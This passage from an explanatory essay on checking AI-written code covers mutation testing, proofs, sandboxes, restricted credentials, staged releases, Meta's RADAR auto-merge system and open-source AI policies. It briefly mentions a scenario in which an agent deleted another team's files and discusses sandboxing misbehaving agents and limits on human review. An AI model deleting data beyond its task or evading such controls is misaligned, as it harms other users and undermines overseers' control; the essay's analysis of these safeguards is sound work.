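Mutation testing checks whether a project's tests catch faults deliberately added to its code. *SWE-ABS* used a similar idea when it added benchmark tests to catch deliberately faulty patches. Mutation testing can take a lot of computing time, since running a five-minute test suite on each of 1,000 changes takes about 83 hours.

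Neither property-based nor mutation testing supplies a requirement that nobody thought of.

### Proofs and wrong specifications

A proof can show that code meets a written specification for every possible input. The rule from the property-based test can serve as the specification for `page_count`, with *p* = (*n* + *size* − 1) // *size*:

```
for all whole numbers n >= 0 and size >= 1:
    (p - 1) * size  <  n  <=  p * size
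```

To prove it, write *n* + *size* − 1 as *p* × *size* + *r*, where the remainder *r* is between 0 and *size* − 1. Rearranging gives *n* = *p* × *size* − (*size* − 1 − *r*). The part in brackets is also between 0 and *size* − 1, so *n* is at most *p* × *size* and greater than (*p* − 1) × *size*.

A program called a proof checker can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it. A person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what the software should do.

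Suppose the specification required only that the pages have room for all the items, or *n* ≤ *p* × *size*. The wrong formula `n // size + 1` meets that condition, and so does a function that gives every item its own page, so a model could prove either one correct. Similarly, `download_export` meets the specification "return the export with this number", which doesn't cover who owns the export.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. The one above assumes whole numbers can be any size, as they can in Python, but in many languages *n* + *size* − 1 can exceed the largest number the program can store. A correct `page_count` also doesn't help the export feature if the export code still divides by ten.

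Proofs suit parts of a program with a short, stable specification, such as a sorting function or a file format. They are much less useful for a request like "make the search page easier to use", where much of the work is finding out what users want.

### Limiting the damage

Some measures limit what a faulty change or a misbehaving agent can do. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can edit and run code without reaching the rest of the system. If the agent installs a malicious package there, the package can read only what is inside the sandbox, so a sandbox that contains the company's passwords gives much less protection.

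Restricted credentials give an agent only the access its task requires. An agent fixing `page_count` needs a copy of the repository and permission to open a pull request, but not permission to merge it or read customer data. In Gray Swan's shared-cache scenario, an agent with permission to delete only its own files could not have deleted the other team's files.

A staged release sends a finished change to a small group of users first, and if something goes wrong, a rollback restores the previous version. Suppose a website with 100,000 visits a day sends 1% of them to the new version for one day. A fault that crashes one visit in 100 would cause about ten crashes, instead of 1,000, before engineers roll the change back. But a fault that affects one visit in 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing during the trial.

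Staged release works only for faults that somebody can detect. If a bug lets Bob download Alice's export, the website records a normal download. A rollback also can't recover data that has leaked, and it may not restore records that the new version deleted.

### How Meta merges some changes without human review

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, combines several of these checks to decide which changes people need to review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe its system, RADAR. For most changes written by AI tools, it works roughly like this:

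```
if the tool that wrote the change isn't approved:     send to a person
if the change touches an excluded area:               send to a person
if its predicted risk is above the limit:             send to a person
if the reviewing model finds any risk,
   or its confidence is below 8 out of 10:            send to a person
otherwise:  wait, so that a person can still object, then merge
```

The excluded areas include open-source code and code covered by financial-reporting law. One of the AI tools, RACER, follows prewritten instructions in a sandbox to do particular jobs, such as removing unused code. Each set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts, and has a daily limit on merged changes. Meta can also pause automatic merging for any use that causes trouble, and it releases changes in stages.

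RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Compared with other changes, the ones it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate, and engineers reverted them at one-third the rate.

RADAR is designed to select safe changes, so these figures don't show that automated review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes, as scored by Meta's model, include 60% of those that cause incidents. In that case, the other 90% would have an incident rate about 13 times lower than the riskiest 10%, even if nobody reviewed anything. The results do show that a company can merge many carefully chosen changes this way with few recorded incidents.

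### Who answers for the code

Open-source projects have different rules for AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the operating system NetBSD requires written approval for them from its core developers.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, allows AI-written code. Its *AI Coding Assistants* rules require the person who submits a change to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to contribute the code. Contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model.

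The kernel's rules also address false alarms. An AI assistant that finds a serious-looking bug must try to produce a working demonstration of it, then write and test a fix. If it can't do one of these things, it must say so, because maintainers already waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A person, not the assistant, must send any report.

Debian, another Linux distribution, voted on its AI policy in August 2026. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* reports that the options ranged from a full ban to acceptance with conditions, and that developers chose one called "Responsible Use of Generative AI". Under Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output, and are accountable for whatever they submit. They are encouraged but not required to disclose AI use. Help Net Security's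 *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that a maintainer therefore may not know whether a person or a model wrote a change.

Guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, require human review of every pull request, according to Newman and colleagues. They also quote the opposite rule from the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

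### Whether a person must read every change

The case for reading everything is partly about responsibility. An agent can't be sued or lose its job, and someone who hasn't read a change can't easily vouch for it. A reader may also notice that the request itself was wrong, which a test or proof based on that request can't reveal. Reading also keeps people familiar with their software. One developer told Newman and colleagues that code review was their main way of understanding what was happening in the product, so they were reluctant to automate it.

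In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that requiring people to review AI-written code gives false reassurance. Reviewers facing a long queue of plausible code approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review most changes and that people review those an agent is uncertain about. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

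The evidence supports Monperrus's criticism of human review better than the claim that agents can replace it. At the firm He and colleagues studied, humans approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. But much of Monperrus's evidence about agents is the number of benchmark tasks they solve, and passing those tests often doesn't mean a patch is correct. Monperrus also describes agent reviews as deterministic (the same code always gets the same review), but in Song's experiment, only about half of the findings from two reviews by the same model overlapped.

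The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Debian and the Linux kernel place the duty to review on the person who submits the code, and Monperrus keeps people in charge of the riskiest changes. They differ mainly on routine changes that an agent writes and submits by itself. Careful human review may not be a realistic alternative to automated checks for these, because a reviewer with too many changes may approve them without looking closely.

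A company could compare human and automated review by randomly assigning low-risk changes to one or the other. If one change in 1,000 normally causes an incident, the company would need about 23,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Meta's RADAR has handled 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough within days, but its engineers would have to read half of them.
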